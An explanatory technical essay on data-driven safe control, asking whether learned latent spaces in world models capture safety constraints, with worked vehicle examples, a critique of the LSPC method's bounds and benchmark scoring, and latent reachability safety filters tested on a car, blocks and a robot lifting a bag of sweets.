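# Whether a learned latent space can capture every safety constraint in data-driven safe control

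## What it means for a latent space to capture a safety constraint

Safe control is the part of control engineering that tries to keep a machine out of conditions its designers count as failures, such as a car touching an obstacle or a pan overheating. In classical methods, an engineer starts by writing a mathematical model of how the machine moves and a formula for what counts as failure, but for many tasks nobody can write both by hand. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, had a robot arm pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. A person recognizes a spill in a camera image at once, but equations for the gripper, the soft bag, the loose sweets and the table together would be extremely hard to write.

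Data-driven safe control replaces handwritten components with ones learned from recordings. In one large branch, a neural network compresses the sensor readings into a list of numbers called a latent, and the later steps (recognizing failure, predicting what comes next, deciding when to intervene) work on those numbers. If the compression loses information that safety depends on, no later step that works from the latent alone can recover it. Whether a latent space can capture every safety constraint therefore matters in practice, and the answer depends heavily on what "capture" means.

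### The basic objects

The state of a system is its full physical condition. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) defines it as the quantities needed to predict how the system or its reward will change.

In a simple simulation by Nakamura and colleagues, a car drives on a flat surface at a constant 1 metre per second, and the controller can only steer. The state is three numbers, two for position and one for heading. The observation, meaning what the sensors measure about the state, is a color image of 128 by 128 pixels plus the heading. The encoder is a learned function that turns the observation into the latent, a list of 544 numbers, and the latent space is the space of all such lists. The latent is much shorter than the image, which has roughly 49,000 values, but much longer than the state. Its length alone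 does not guarantee that it captures the state's three numbers.

A world model combines an encoder with a learned rule that predicts the next latent from the current latent and an action. A computer can use it to simulate the consequences of an action without moving the real machine. Nakamura and colleagues trained theirs on offline data, a fixed set of recorded transitions with no further interaction during training. The data came from 2,000 drives with random steering.

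The car has to avoid a disc of radius 0.5 metres. The failure set, the states that count as violations, contains every state whose position is inside the disc, whatever the heading. A safety function h gives each state a number that is negative exactly when the state is unsafe. If the disc is centered at the origin, h = x² + y² − 0.25 is one such function. No such formula was available for the bag of sweets, so Nakamura and colleagues trained a classifier on labeled images.

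A safe system must be able to stay out of the failure set in the future, as well as being outside it now. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats it as the field's basic problem that an action can violate nothing now and still commit the system to a later failure. The car's tightest turn, at 1.25 radians per second, has a radius of 0.8 metres, so a car aimed straight at the middle of the disc can no longer miss it once the gap to the edge is down to about half a metre. At that point h is still 0.8, well above zero.

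What a designer wants, then, is a set of states that is forward invariant, so that a system starting inside it stays inside it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define safety in just this way. They trace the test for it to Nagumo in the 1940s: for a smooth h whose slope does not vanish on the boundary, the set where h ≥ 0 is invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at any boundary point. A barrier function carries the idea over to systems that one can steer. The function h is a barrier function if in every state some available action u achieves

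$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the set h may fall quickly. Near the boundary the permitted rate of fall shrinks to nothing, so a controller that respects the inequality never crosses. The car's h fails this test, because a car pointed at the disc from a few centimetres away has no steering command that satisfies it. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, make the general point that a geometric description of failure does not by itself guarantee that any input can prevent a future violation. Finding a barrier function is separate work from describing the failure set, and usually harder.

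A safety filter sits between the ordinary controller and the machine, checks each proposed action, and replaces or corrects any that threaten safety. Ames and colleagues describe a filter that looks for the action closest to the proposed one that still satisfies the barrier inequality. Other filters switch to a backup policy, such as braking. Kim, Menon and colleagues require a backup policy to bring the system from the surrounding states to a known safe resting set within a fixed time, without a failure on the way, and to keep it there forever. The states from which the backup succeeds form the recoverable set.

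*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) simulates a maze in which a ball rolls toward a goal and the backup brings it to rest by braking for ten actions. Suppose a filter accepts an action only when the next state is recoverable, and brakes otherwise. Then the ball never leaves the recoverable set, because one step of braking from a recoverable state keeps it on the same successful stopping path, with one fewer step to go. This argument holds only if the filter uses the true state and the dynamics are not random. The filter also refuses to enter states that braking cannot rescue, even if a swerve could.

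A learned filter gives each proposed action a danger score and blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. Conformal calibration uses held-out unsafe cases to set the threshold so that the filter accepts a new unsafe case with at most a chosen probability. This guarantee requires the held-out cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution.

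### At every moment, or on average

Two methods can both carry the word "safe" and promise quite different things. In reinforcement learning, where a controller learns from rewards, the usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. Each step incurs a cost c when something goes wrong, and the controller, or policy, must keep the expected total below a limit κ:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \kappa.$$

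Here s and a are the state and action at step t, and the discount factor γ gives later costs less weight. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sets this target for a method that learns from offline data and expresses the constraint in a latent space. A state-wise constraint instead requires the cost to stay under its limit at every step of every run. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) motivates this constraint with the example of a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass stands on a stable surface. A limit on average cost could still allow the robot to drop some glasses.

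Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and the limit on average cost is 0.1. Ignoring discounting, a controller that crashes in one run out of ten satisfies the constraint. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its own guarantee likewise limits the average cost across runs and does not bound the cost of each run. It also proves a statement that holds "with high probability". This refers to the probability that the policies chosen during learning meet the limit on average, not the probability that a particular run is safe.

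Some formulations fall in between. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes one in which the total cost of a run must stay under the limit with probability one. This rules out unlucky runs that exceed the limit, though every run may still contain violations up to the limit.

With a well-chosen cost, a constraint on an average can also limit the probability of a violation in a single run, as *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows. Without discounting, the cost counts the unsafe steps in a run, and the constraint requires the expected count to be at most δ. A run with any violation has a count of at least one, so the probability of a violation is also at most δ. The converse does not hold, because a controller that fails in one run out of a hundred, and then stays in failure for fifty steps, has an expected count of 0.5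 although its chance of failing is only 0.01. If costs cannot be negative and the limit is zero, the average constraint forbids all violations apart from events of probability zero, but limits in practice are usually above zero.

### Four things "capture" can mean

The least demanding reading is detection, which means one can tell from the latent whether the system is in the failure set now. Even this can fail. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and counted overheating as the failure. An ordinary camera image does not reliably show the temperature, a problem they call an estimation gap.

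Prediction requires more information, because the latent must hold enough to work out which actions lead to unavoidable failure. In a second task from the paper, a robot tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice. The camera shows a spill once rice lies on the plate, but before that, nothing in the image shows whether tilting the bottle will cause one. The paper calls this a prediction gap.

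The next reading, transfer, concerns whether a safety proof about the latent model carries over to the real system. Checking a barrier function on a small latent model can take much less computation than checking it on the full system, which is a large part of why latent spaces appeal to control theorists. But Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* that the latent model is a computational convenience. A guarantee about it is of little use until it is carried over to the real system. One ingredient for doing so is a certificate, a function of the latent state that never overestimates how safe the true state is. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, write this as φ(E(x)) ≤ h(x) for every state x that the system can reach, where E is the encoder, φ is the certificate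 and h(x) is the true state's safety margin.

The phrase "every safety constraint" suggests completeness, meaning that the latent also covers constraints nobody named during training. Read literally, this is impossible for any encoder that merges states. If two different states share a latent, someone might still want to impose the constraint "never be in the first of these two states", and it can't be checked from the latent. A weaker version would cover only the constraints that people would plausibly come to care about, but nobody has that list. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy describe the difficulty as one of "unknown unknowns". When an engineer picks the state variables by hand, a missing measurement is at least a known gap, and classical estimators such as the Kalman filter can track the uncertainty. A learned latent space may lack the variable without any sign that it is missing.

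### A vehicle with four states

An invented example shows how these readings differ. A vehicle rolls toward a wall, and the only failure is touching the wall. The vehicle is either far from the wall or near it, and its brakes are either good or worn, which makes four states. At each step it can drive on or brake. The encoder keeps the distance and discards the condition of the brakes.

| State | Latent | Drive on | Brake |
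|---|---|---|---|
| Far, good brakes | far | moves to near, good brakes | stops in time |
| Far, worn brakes | far | moves to near, worn brakes | stops in time |
| Near, good brakes | near | hits the wall | stops in time |
| Near, worn brakes | near | hits the wall | hits the wall |

The latent can be used to detect whether the vehicle is touching the wall, because contact depends only on distance, which the latent contains. This encoder would therefore pass a test that only compared the latent with the current safety label.

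Prediction from the latent "far" fails because it doesn't distinguish a vehicle with worn brakes from one with good brakes. With worn brakes, driving on from far away leads to a state in which both actions end at the wall, while with good brakes driving on is harmless. The states that share a latent form a fiber, and this fiber is mixed, or "contaminated" in the term that Mootz, Amani and Akhavian use, because the same action is safe for one of its states and unsafe for the other. A filter that uses only the latent must either accept the action for both vehicles or refuse it for both. If it accepts, the vehicle with worn brakes will hit the wall, and if it refuses, the vehicle with good brakes can never approach the wall, even if it needs to reach a loading dock there.

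A safety proof about a learned model can hold for the real system even where the model predicts wrongly, if the proof is cautious enough. Suppose nearly all the recordings come from vehicles with good brakes, so the learned model predicts a safe stop whenever a vehicle brakes near the wall. One can then correctly prove that the rule "drive on when far, brake when near" never leads to a collision in the model, but a real vehicle with worn brakes that follows the rule hits the wall. A more cautious proof treats "near" as unsafe and requires the vehicle to brake while still far away. This proof transfers to real vehicles, because every vehicle that starts far from the wall then stops in time, whatever its brakes.

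Completeness fails if we add a sensible rule, such as one that no vehicle may drive on worn brakes. Two of the four states immediately violate this rule, and the latent does not identify which vehicles are in them. Giving the encoder the brake condition would fix both this failure and the prediction problem, but another rule could depend on something else the latent omits, such as the weight of the load.

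The same fleet shows why it matters whether a safety constraint applies on average or to each vehicle. Suppose one vehicle in a hundred has worn brakes, a collision has a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.02. If every vehicle starts far away and follows the rule "drive on when far, brake when near", the expected cost is 0.01, which is within the limit, but every vehicle with worn brakes hits the wall. An encoder that leaves out brake condition is therefore good enough for the average constraint, but it can't be used to keep each vehicle safe under that rule.

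### From data to deployment

In a real system the latent is one link in a longer chain:

1. People or automatic controllers operate the machine and record what happens.
2. Sensors turn each physical state into an observation.
3. The encoder compresses each observation into a latent.
4. A learned rule predicts how the latent changes under each action.
5. Labels or costs attached to the recordings bring the safety constraint into the latent space.
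6. A safety filter or a learned policy uses the latent to settle which actions the machine may take, sometimes with a certificate behind it.
7. Engineers calibrate the result on held-out cases and test it.
8. The machine goes to work.

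## Learning constraints as a distribution of low-cost actions

Recordings with cost labels hold some information about safety because they show which actions someone took in a state and what cost followed. In a 2025 ICLR paper, Koirala and colleagues turn that information into a constraint with Latent Safety-Prioritized Constraints (LSPC). They train a generative model to imitate the low-cost actions in the data, then use a second network to find high-reward actions among those the model can produce.

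The car's encoder compressed an image, but the LSPC encoder takes a state and an action together and produces a latent, a list of 32 numbers, that describes the action. A decoder turns the latent back into an action. The decoder also receives the full state, so compression cannot lose information about a vehicle's worn brakes as long as the recorded state includes it. This latent space has to capture the constraint, meaning that some region of it should decode only to acceptable actions.

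### From cost labels to a policy

LSPC starts by estimating how much cost each recorded action leads to. One network, $Q_c(s,a)$, estimates the total discounted cost after action a in state s, and another, $V_c(s)$, estimates the cost to expect from the state itself. Koirala and colleagues train both by implicit Q-learning, a technique that evaluates only actions in the data, since estimates for actions nobody recorded tend to be badly wrong. $Q_c$ learns to match the cost of the current step plus γ times $V_c$ at the next state. $V_c$ learns from the $Q_c$ values of the recorded actions by minimizing the average of

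$$|0.7-\mathbf 1(u<0)|\,u^2,\qquad u=V_c(s)-Q_c(s,a),$$

where $\mathbf 1(u<0)$ is 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. An ordinary squared error would give the mean. The unequal weights give an expectile, which is a kind of mean pulled to one side. Take a vehicle near a wall, with equally many recordings of braking, at a cost of 0, and of driving on, at a cost of 1. The mean cost is 0.5, and the loss above gives 0.3.

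Koirala and colleagues describe the asymmetry as a guard against underestimating cost, but the loss as printed lowers the estimate. They do guard against underestimation elsewhere, by taking the larger of two $Q_c$ estimates. The lower estimate is reasonable if the controller will keep choosing lower-cost actions, but optimistic if the controller pursues reward, because its later actions may be less careful than the estimate assumes.

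Next comes the generative model, a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). In ordinary training, its encoder and decoder learn to reconstruct recorded actions, while a penalty keeps the latents close to a fixed distribution called the prior, here a bell curve centered at zero in each of the 32 coordinates. Afterwards one can draw a latent from the prior, decode it, and get an action that resembles the recorded ones. LSPC changes this by giving each recorded action the weight

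$$w(s,a)=\exp\big(\lambda\,(V_c(s)-Q_c(s,a))\big),$$

with λ = 2 and a cap of 200, so that cheap actions count for more.

Near the wall, braking gets about 7.4 times the weight of driving on. If half the recorded vehicles braked, driving on still makes up 12 percent of the weighted data. If nine in ten drove on, it makes up 55 percent, and a model that fitted the weighted data perfectly would hit the wall more often than not. Larger cost differences make the weights differ much more, and in the benchmark tasks costs can add up over many steps. But the weight depends only on how an action compares with others from the same state. If every recorded action there leads to the same disaster, $Q_c$ equals $V_c$, each action gets a weight of 1, and the decoder learns to reproduce all of them. The loss does not include the cost limit κ. For the driving tasks, the team added an absolute rule that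 gives zero weight to transitions whose cost value exceeds 0.02.

The "safe" policy, LSPC-S, uses only latents whose coordinates all lie within 0.25 of zero, the center of the prior. The reasoning is that the prior is densest there, so the decoder should produce typical, low-cost actions, whereas it was trained on few examples far from the center. This is sound for one or two coordinates but much less clear for 32. A single coordinate drawn from the prior lands within 0.25 of zero about 20 percent of the time, but the chance that all 32 do is about 3 in 10²³. If the trained encoder matches the prior, the decoder was trained on practically no latents from this central box. The problem would be smaller if the encoder left most coordinates unused. Either way, the loss does not place lower-cost actions nearer the center.

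Finally, the LSPC-O policy adds a second encoder, which takes the state alone and picks a latent that should lead to high reward. A squashing function keeps the latent inside a box, with each coordinate between −ε and ε, and the decoder stays frozen. The second encoder trains on recorded actions weighted by their reward advantage. Its loss ignores cost, so a dangerous action gets the same weight as a harmless one with the same advantage. Only the frozen decoder and the box constrain the policy's actions, and Koirala and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder can exploit errors in the decoder to reach unsafe ones. They also tried training the CVAE for reward and the second encoder to lower cost. With a narrow box, the second encoder could do little to lower cost, which suggests that the CVAE mostly determines the range of behavior.

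Both main ideas in LSPC appeared in earlier work. PLAS, which had no safety goal, also confined a policy to part of a variational autoencoder's latent space. *Let Offline RL Flow* (2022) showed that larger latent values lead to more actions unlike those in the data. *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) trained a latent safety variable for robots that learn new grasping tasks from old recordings. The variable summarizes a window of recent states, so it can include context missing from the current image, such as where a person was standing. Training raises the probability of actions labeled safe and lowers that of actions labeled unsafe. LSPC's weights are always positive, so they never directly lower an action's probability. Slack and colleagues began with a constraint that unsafe actions should rarely be likely, but they found it hard to optimize and trained on a substitute objective.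 In their tests, SAFER had more successes and fewer violations than earlier skill-learning methods, but training on the substitute does not confirm that the original constraint holds.

### What the benchmark scores mean

Koirala and colleagues tested LSPC on 28 simulated tasks from DSRL, a public collection of datasets for safe reinforcement learning. In the MetaDrive tasks, a car incurs costs for collisions, leaving the road and speeding. Safety Gymnasium has cars that must avoid hazards and legged or swimming robots with a speed limit. Bullet Safety Gym has balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots that must stay inside a safe region or below a speed limit. The team scored each method with three random seeds and three cost limits, which were 10, 20 and 40 per run in MetaDrive and Bullet Safety Gym, and 20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gymnasium. A result counts as safe if its normalized cost, the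 total cost of a run divided by the limit, averages below 1. The table includes FISOR, a competing method that aims to rule out violations in every state.

| Task family | LSPC-S reward | LSPC-S cost | LSPC-O reward | LSPC-O cost | FISOR reward | FISOR cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Safety Gymnasium (11) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
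| Bullet Safety Gym (8) | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.03 |

LSPC-O earns more reward than FISOR in every family. Its average normalized cost is higher than FISOR's but still well below 1, and it passes every task. LSPC-S fails one, Walker2dVel, where a two-legged robot must walk without exceeding a speed limit. Its normalized cost there is 1.28, while LSPC-O has a cost of 0.02 and earns more reward. LSPC-O, the reward-seeking variant, has a lower cost than LSPC-S on eight of the 28 tasks, and Walker2dVel is the most extreme case. This suggests that latents near the center are not dependably the cautious choice.

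Averaging over three limits also makes the pass mark looser than it looks. LSPC does not use the limit in training, so the same policy can be tested against all three. With limits of 10, 20 and 40, a policy with an average cost of 17 per run scores 0.99 and counts as safe, although it exceeds the strictest limit by 70%. On Walker2dVel, where the limits are 20, 40 and 80, the score of 1.28 corresponds to a cost of about 44 per run, which meets only the limit of 80.

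LSPC's results were less favorable when Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reran it with stricter limits in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*. They used a single limit of 10 for Safety Gymnasium and 5 for the other two families. LSPC's average normalized cost was 1.29 in Safety Gymnasium, 0.32 in Bullet Safety Gym and 1.22 in MetaDrive, and it exceeded the limit on 11 of 26 tasks. Much of the change in MetaDrive may come from the limit alone, since LSPC-O's original 0.29 corresponds to about 5 units of cost per run, or a score of 0.99 against a limit of 5. In CarButton1, a navigation task, the cost itself was much higher in the rerun, at about 34 per run, whereas the original scores imply 4 or 5 for either variant. All of these figures are averages over runs, so they don't show how bad the worst runs were.

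### A bound that starts from a safe policy

Koirala and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the expected cost can exceed κ. Call the learned policy π, the CVAE's safe policy $\pi_s$ and the optimal policy π*. The proof measures the distance between policies by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and infinite when the first produces actions that the second never does. The assumptions are that the divergence of π from $\pi_s$ is at most $e_1$, and that of $\pi_s$ from π* at most $e_2$. Then

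$$V_c^{\pi}-\kappa\;\le\;\frac{2C_m}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{e_1}{2}}+\sqrt{\frac{e_2}{2}}\right),$$

where $V_c^{\pi}$ is the expected total discounted cost of π from the start of a run, $C_m$ is the largest possible cost of one step and γ is the discount factor.

The square roots come from Pinsker's inequality, which says that two distributions with a KL divergence of e have a total variation distance of at most √(e/2), so the probability they give any event differs by at most that much. Adding the two distances bounds the gap between π and π*. One factor of 1/(1−γ) arises because different actions lead to different states, and the other comes from adding up costs over time. This shows that the cost of π cannot be much higher than the cost of π*. The last step of the proof adds that the cost of π* is at most κ.

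The conclusion about safety depends entirely on that last step. Earlier in the paper, Koirala and colleagues define π* as the policy with the highest reward, without considering cost, so it may well break the limit. Defining π* as the best policy among those that respect κ would fix this. The theorem then shows only that a policy close enough to a safe one is nearly safe. It does not show that LSPC finds such a policy, and nobody can measure the distance to π* without having π*.

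The closeness assumptions are also hard to satisfy. If π* always picks one exact steering angle in a given state while $\pi_s$ chooses from a range of angles, $e_2$ is infinite. The latent box does not guarantee a small $e_1$ either. Any distribution of latents confined to a box of half-width 0.25 in 32 dimensions has a KL divergence of at least 52 from the prior. The decoder may reduce this divergence by mapping many latents to similar actions, but the method does not ensure this.

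Even with generous values, the bound is far too loose to use. Koirala and colleagues set γ to 0.99 in their experiments. With $C_m$ = 1 and $e_1 = e_2$ = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 2,828, but the total discounted cost of any policy is at most 1/(1−0.99) = 100. Both divergences would have to fall below about 0.0000125 before the bound excluded any policy. The theorem also bounds discounted cost, whereas the benchmark adds up costs without discounting. In a driving run of 1,000 steps, the benchmark counts a collision at step 500 in full, while the theorem counts less than a hundredth of its cost.

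### The missing density ratio

In an appendix, Koirala and colleagues argue that the violation shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. For this they need to pass from errors in the states that π* visits to errors in the states that the data contain. Let D(s) be the total variation distance between π and π* in state s, and let d*(s) and $d_b(s)$ be the shares of time that the optimal policy and the data spend there. The argument runs

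$$\mathbb E_{d^*}[D(s)]=\mathbb E_{d_b}\!\left[\frac{d^*(s)}{d_b(s)}\,D(s)\right]\le \mathbb E_{d_b}[D(s)].$$

The equality is a standard reweighting, valid if the data include every state that π* visits. The inequality drops the ratio on the grounds that its mean under the data is 1. This does not follow, because the ratio can be large in the same states where the error is large, and a counterexample needs only two states.

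| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Share under the optimal policy | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Ratio | about 0.01 | 99 |
| Error of the learned policy | 0 | 1 |

The mean of the ratio is 0.99 × (0.01/0.99) + 0.01 × 99 = 1, as the proof requires. The true average error under the optimal policy is 0.99, far above the claimed upper bound of 0.01. These numbers are extreme, but the pattern is common in offline learning, where a policy is likely to be worst in the states with the fewest recordings.

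The step would be valid under a coverage condition, that some finite number B satisfies d*(s) ≤ B·$d_b(s)$ in every state. The data would then contain each state at least 1/B times as often as the optimal policy visits it, and the average error under π* would be at most B times the average error on the data. In the example, B is 99 and the corrected bound is 0.99, which equals the true value. B cannot be computed from the dataset alone, since that again requires knowing which states π* visits. Koirala and colleagues assume much less, only that the data contain at least one safe sample, and suggest that with enough training even one should suffice, but a single safe action in one state does not show which actions are safe in the others.

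The rest of the convergence proof also has gaps. By the central limit theorem, the difference between a sample average and the true mean, multiplied by √N for N samples, approaches a bell curve of fixed width. In the proof, this product goes to zero, which would require a width of zero. The stated rate of 1/N^(0.25+v) for any positive v would let the error shrink arbitrarily fast, because v can be as large as one likes. The proof also concerns a policy fitted directly to π* at the recorded states, which is impossible without π*, whereas LSPC trains by weighted imitation. So the theorem does not show that LSPC becomes safe with more data, even in the limit.

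### The width of the box

Koirala and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they have no theory linking ε to cost. In the MetaDrive task they examined, a wider box gave LSPC-O more reward and more cost. They set ε to 0.25 for most tasks and widened the box to 0.6 for seven of the eight Bullet Safety Gym tasks, to compete better with the other methods. Someone with a simulator can try several widths and count the violations, but someone with only a fixed dataset and a real machine would have to choose ε without that check. *ReFORM* (2026) likens such limits on latent size to the penalty weights in other offline methods, which are sensitive and need tuning for every task and dataset.

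Keswani and colleagues built FOCAL on the LSPC code but let the sampling width vary with the state. FOCAL estimates the worst future violation and samples closer to the center as that estimate approaches the unsafe threshold. It then draws 16 candidate actions and discards those it rates unsafe. It met the stricter limits on all 26 tasks. In a comparison using fixed widths on DroneRun, a flying task, narrowing the latent distribution from a scale of 1.0 to 0.1 raised the normalized cost from 0.80 to 1.33. This is evidence against treating the center as safe by default, though it is not a clean test of LSPC-S because narrow sampling also leaves the filter fewer distinct candidates to choose from.

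FOCAL also has a bound. For states and recorded actions it classifies as safe, the estimated hazard of the training target can exceed the danger threshold only by an amount proportional to the size of the reward-seeking adjustment. The bound applies to the learned hazard estimate, which can itself be wrong, and does not cover the actions the decoder produces in use. On three tasks where violations occurred, the hazard estimate for the chosen action was in the safe range at 12.5 to 25.7 percent of the steps that preceded a violation. Keswani and colleagues state that FOCAL gives no guarantee for individual states.

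Other work from 2026 explicitly bounds distribution shift, or how far a learned policy departs from the recorded behavior. *Geometric Control of Out-of-Distribution Shift in Safe Offline RL* (ICML) replaces the CVAE with a normalizing flow, a network that maps latents to actions one to one. It limits how far the policy may move in the latent space and derives upper bounds on the resulting change in the action distribution. Xia and Sun (2026), in *Behavior Regularization with Flow Latent Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also control the shift, using an exactly computable KL divergence between latent distributions. *DeFlow* (2026) bounds the average squared distance between a refined policy and its starting model by the average squared size of the corrections, and notes that this bound holds on average across states but is not guaranteed for each state. Neither Xia and Sun's method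 nor DeFlow is a safety method.

For example, suppose the reference policy draws its latents from a standard normal distribution, and the new policy shifts the mean by a distance of 0.1. The KL divergence between the two is 0.1²/2 = 0.005, so by Pinsker's inequality no event differs in probability by more than 0.05. Decoding both with the same network cannot increase that difference. If the reference policy picks an unsafe action in some state 2 percent of the time, the new one does so at most 7 percent of the time. The shift has a known effect on the distribution of actions, unlike the width of LSPC's box. But a policy with a 7 percent chance of acting unsafely at each of a hundred independent decisions would almost certainly do so at least once, and the bound doesn't establish the 2 percent figure, which requires separate evidence.

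Staying close to the data does not supply that number. *LASER* (2026) describes a line of methods that use a bounded latent space to keep a policy's actions within the range of the recorded ones. Near the wall, driving on falls within that range because nine in ten drivers did it. *Safe Flow Q-Learning* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) addresses the missing number more directly by learning a safety value for each state. It uses conformal calibration to allow for errors from finite data, which again requires calibration cases and future cases to be exchangeable.

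## Learning constraints as a boundary inside a world model

LSPC learns which actions were common in the recordings and incurred low penalties. Another approach learns to recognize failure, then uses a world model to work out which situations make it unavoidable. The constraint becomes a boundary in the latent space between latents from which the machine can still avoid failure and those from which it can't. Nakamura and colleagues call a filter built on this boundary a latent safety filter.

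The method adapts Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes the same kind of boundary from known equations of motion and a known failure set. The latent version replaces the equations with a world model and the failure set with a classifier.

### From recordings to a filter

The first step is to train the world model. For the bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs: 1,000 with random arm movements, 150 in which a person picked up the bag safely, and 150 in which the sweets spilled.

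Next, people label the recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier ℓ learns to give failure latents negative values and safe latents positive ones. Its training loss is max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) for a safe latent z and max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) for a failure latent, where δ is a positive constant. The loss is zero when every safe latent scores at least δ and every failure latent scores at most −δ. The classifier serves as the safety function h, but it takes a latent as input.

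The third step computes a value for each latent:

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(f(z,a))\Big\},$$

where f(z,a) is the next latent that the world model predicts after action a. V(z) is the lowest classifier score the machine will meet from z onward if it always takes the best available action. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. The maximizing action also supplies the backup policy, so nobody has to demonstrate how to recover from danger.

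Some world models predict a distribution of next latents, and the equation then averages V over them. The average can hide a rare failure. If an action leads to a value of −1 one time in ten and to 1 otherwise, the average is 0.8. Nakamura and colleagues note that one could instead use a more cautious measure, such as the worst of several samples.

Finally, the filter predicts the next latent state under the proposed action and allows the action if V at that latent state exceeds a threshold ε. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. A threshold of zero would be enough if V were exact, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 on the real robot to allow for errors.

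### The recursion on a three-step chain

In another version of the example, the vehicle rolling toward a wall has good brakes and four possible positions: far, near, too close, and at the wall. Driving on moves it one position closer. Braking holds it in place when it is far or near, but from "too close" it hits the wall whether it brakes or drives on.

| Position | ℓ | Drive on | Brake | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
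| Far | 3 | near | far | 3 |
| Near | 2 | too close | near | 2 |
| Too close | 1 | contact | contact | −1 |
| Contact | −1 | contact | contact | −1 |

The calculation starts at contact, which is permanent and has value −1, and works backward. From "too close", both actions lead to contact, so the value is min(1, −1) = −1 even though the vehicle has not touched anything. From "near", driving on leads to a state with value −1, while braking keeps the vehicle where it is, with a score of 2, so the value is min(2, max(−1, 2)) = 2. The same reasoning gives 3 for "far".

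A filter with a threshold of 0.3 lets the vehicle drive from "far" to "near", where the value is 2, and then makes it brake. A filter that used only ℓ would let it continue to "too close", where ℓ is still 1.

### Why the recursion needs a discount

The calculation for "near" partly assumed its own answer, because braking leads back to "near". The equation is V = min(2, max(−1, V)), and every number from −1 to 2 solves it. If a computer starts with a guess of zero everywhere and applies the equation repeatedly, the values for both "far" and "near" will stay at zero. In the terms of *λ-Reachability* (2026), the equation is not a contraction, which means that applying it repeatedly need not bring different guesses together.

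Nakamura and colleagues therefore solve a discounted version,

$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(f(z,a))\Big\},$$

with γ below 1. For "near" and γ = 0.9, a guess of 0 becomes 0.2, then 0.38, and eventually approaches 2, with the gap shrinking by a tenth each time. *λ-Reachability* interprets γ as the probability that a run continues for another step. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the original value.

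The discount also makes the value optimistic. It mixes in the current score, which is never lower than the worst score still to come, so the discounted value can't fall below the true one. Suppose ℓ is 1 until an unavoidable failure k steps away, and −1 from then on. The true value is −1, but the discounted value is 1 − 2γᵏ. This is positive, so the machine looks safe, whenever the failure is at least 7 steps away with γ = 0.9, or at least 139 steps away with γ = 0.995. A threshold above zero catches some of these cases, but not those where the failure is far enough ahead.

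### Why the solution is only approximate

The car's true state consists of three numbers, so a computer can solve the recursion on a fine grid. Its latent state has 544 numbers, so even a grid with two points per number would have about 10¹⁶⁴ points.

Nakamura and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning inside the world model. They encode a recorded image, simulate up to 25 steps, and adjust a neural network, the critic, to bring the two sides of the discounted equation closer. They start from recorded images because an arbitrary list of 544 numbers may not correspond to any image, and they keep the runs short because predictions drift. When there are only three steering commands, they can use the critic to compare every action and take the exact maximum. A robot arm has a continuous range of movements, so they train a second network, the actor, to propose the best one, and use its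 proposal in place of the exact maximum.

The trained critic satisfies the equation only approximately, and only near the latents that the simulated runs visited. A small training error does not bound the error at other latents or show that the sign of V is correct.

### Cars, blocks and sweets

The car was a useful first test because the exact answer was available. The latent value function had the wrong sign for 2.4 percent of states. Most of these errors were false alarms, and only 0.3 percent of all states were rated safe when failure was unavoidable. Nakamura and colleagues then tested the backup policy from 250 starting states where an exact controller can avoid the obstacle. It succeeded from 240 of them, compared with 246 for a policy trained on the car's true state.

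In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one unsafe sequence, the classifier flagged only the final image, at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, while the value function flagged step 14, when they began to tip. Without a filter, the controller knocked over a block 18 times in 50 runs, and the latent safety filter reduced this to 10. A competing filter, which estimates the risk of a violation, allowed 14 failures at one setting. A stricter setting reduced them to 11 but left the task unfinished in 35 runs.

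On the real robot, the team deliberately trained a bad controller using demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing could fall out. With open bags, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single sweet. A well-trained controller spilled one sweet in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it, so the filter did not noticeably interfere with it.

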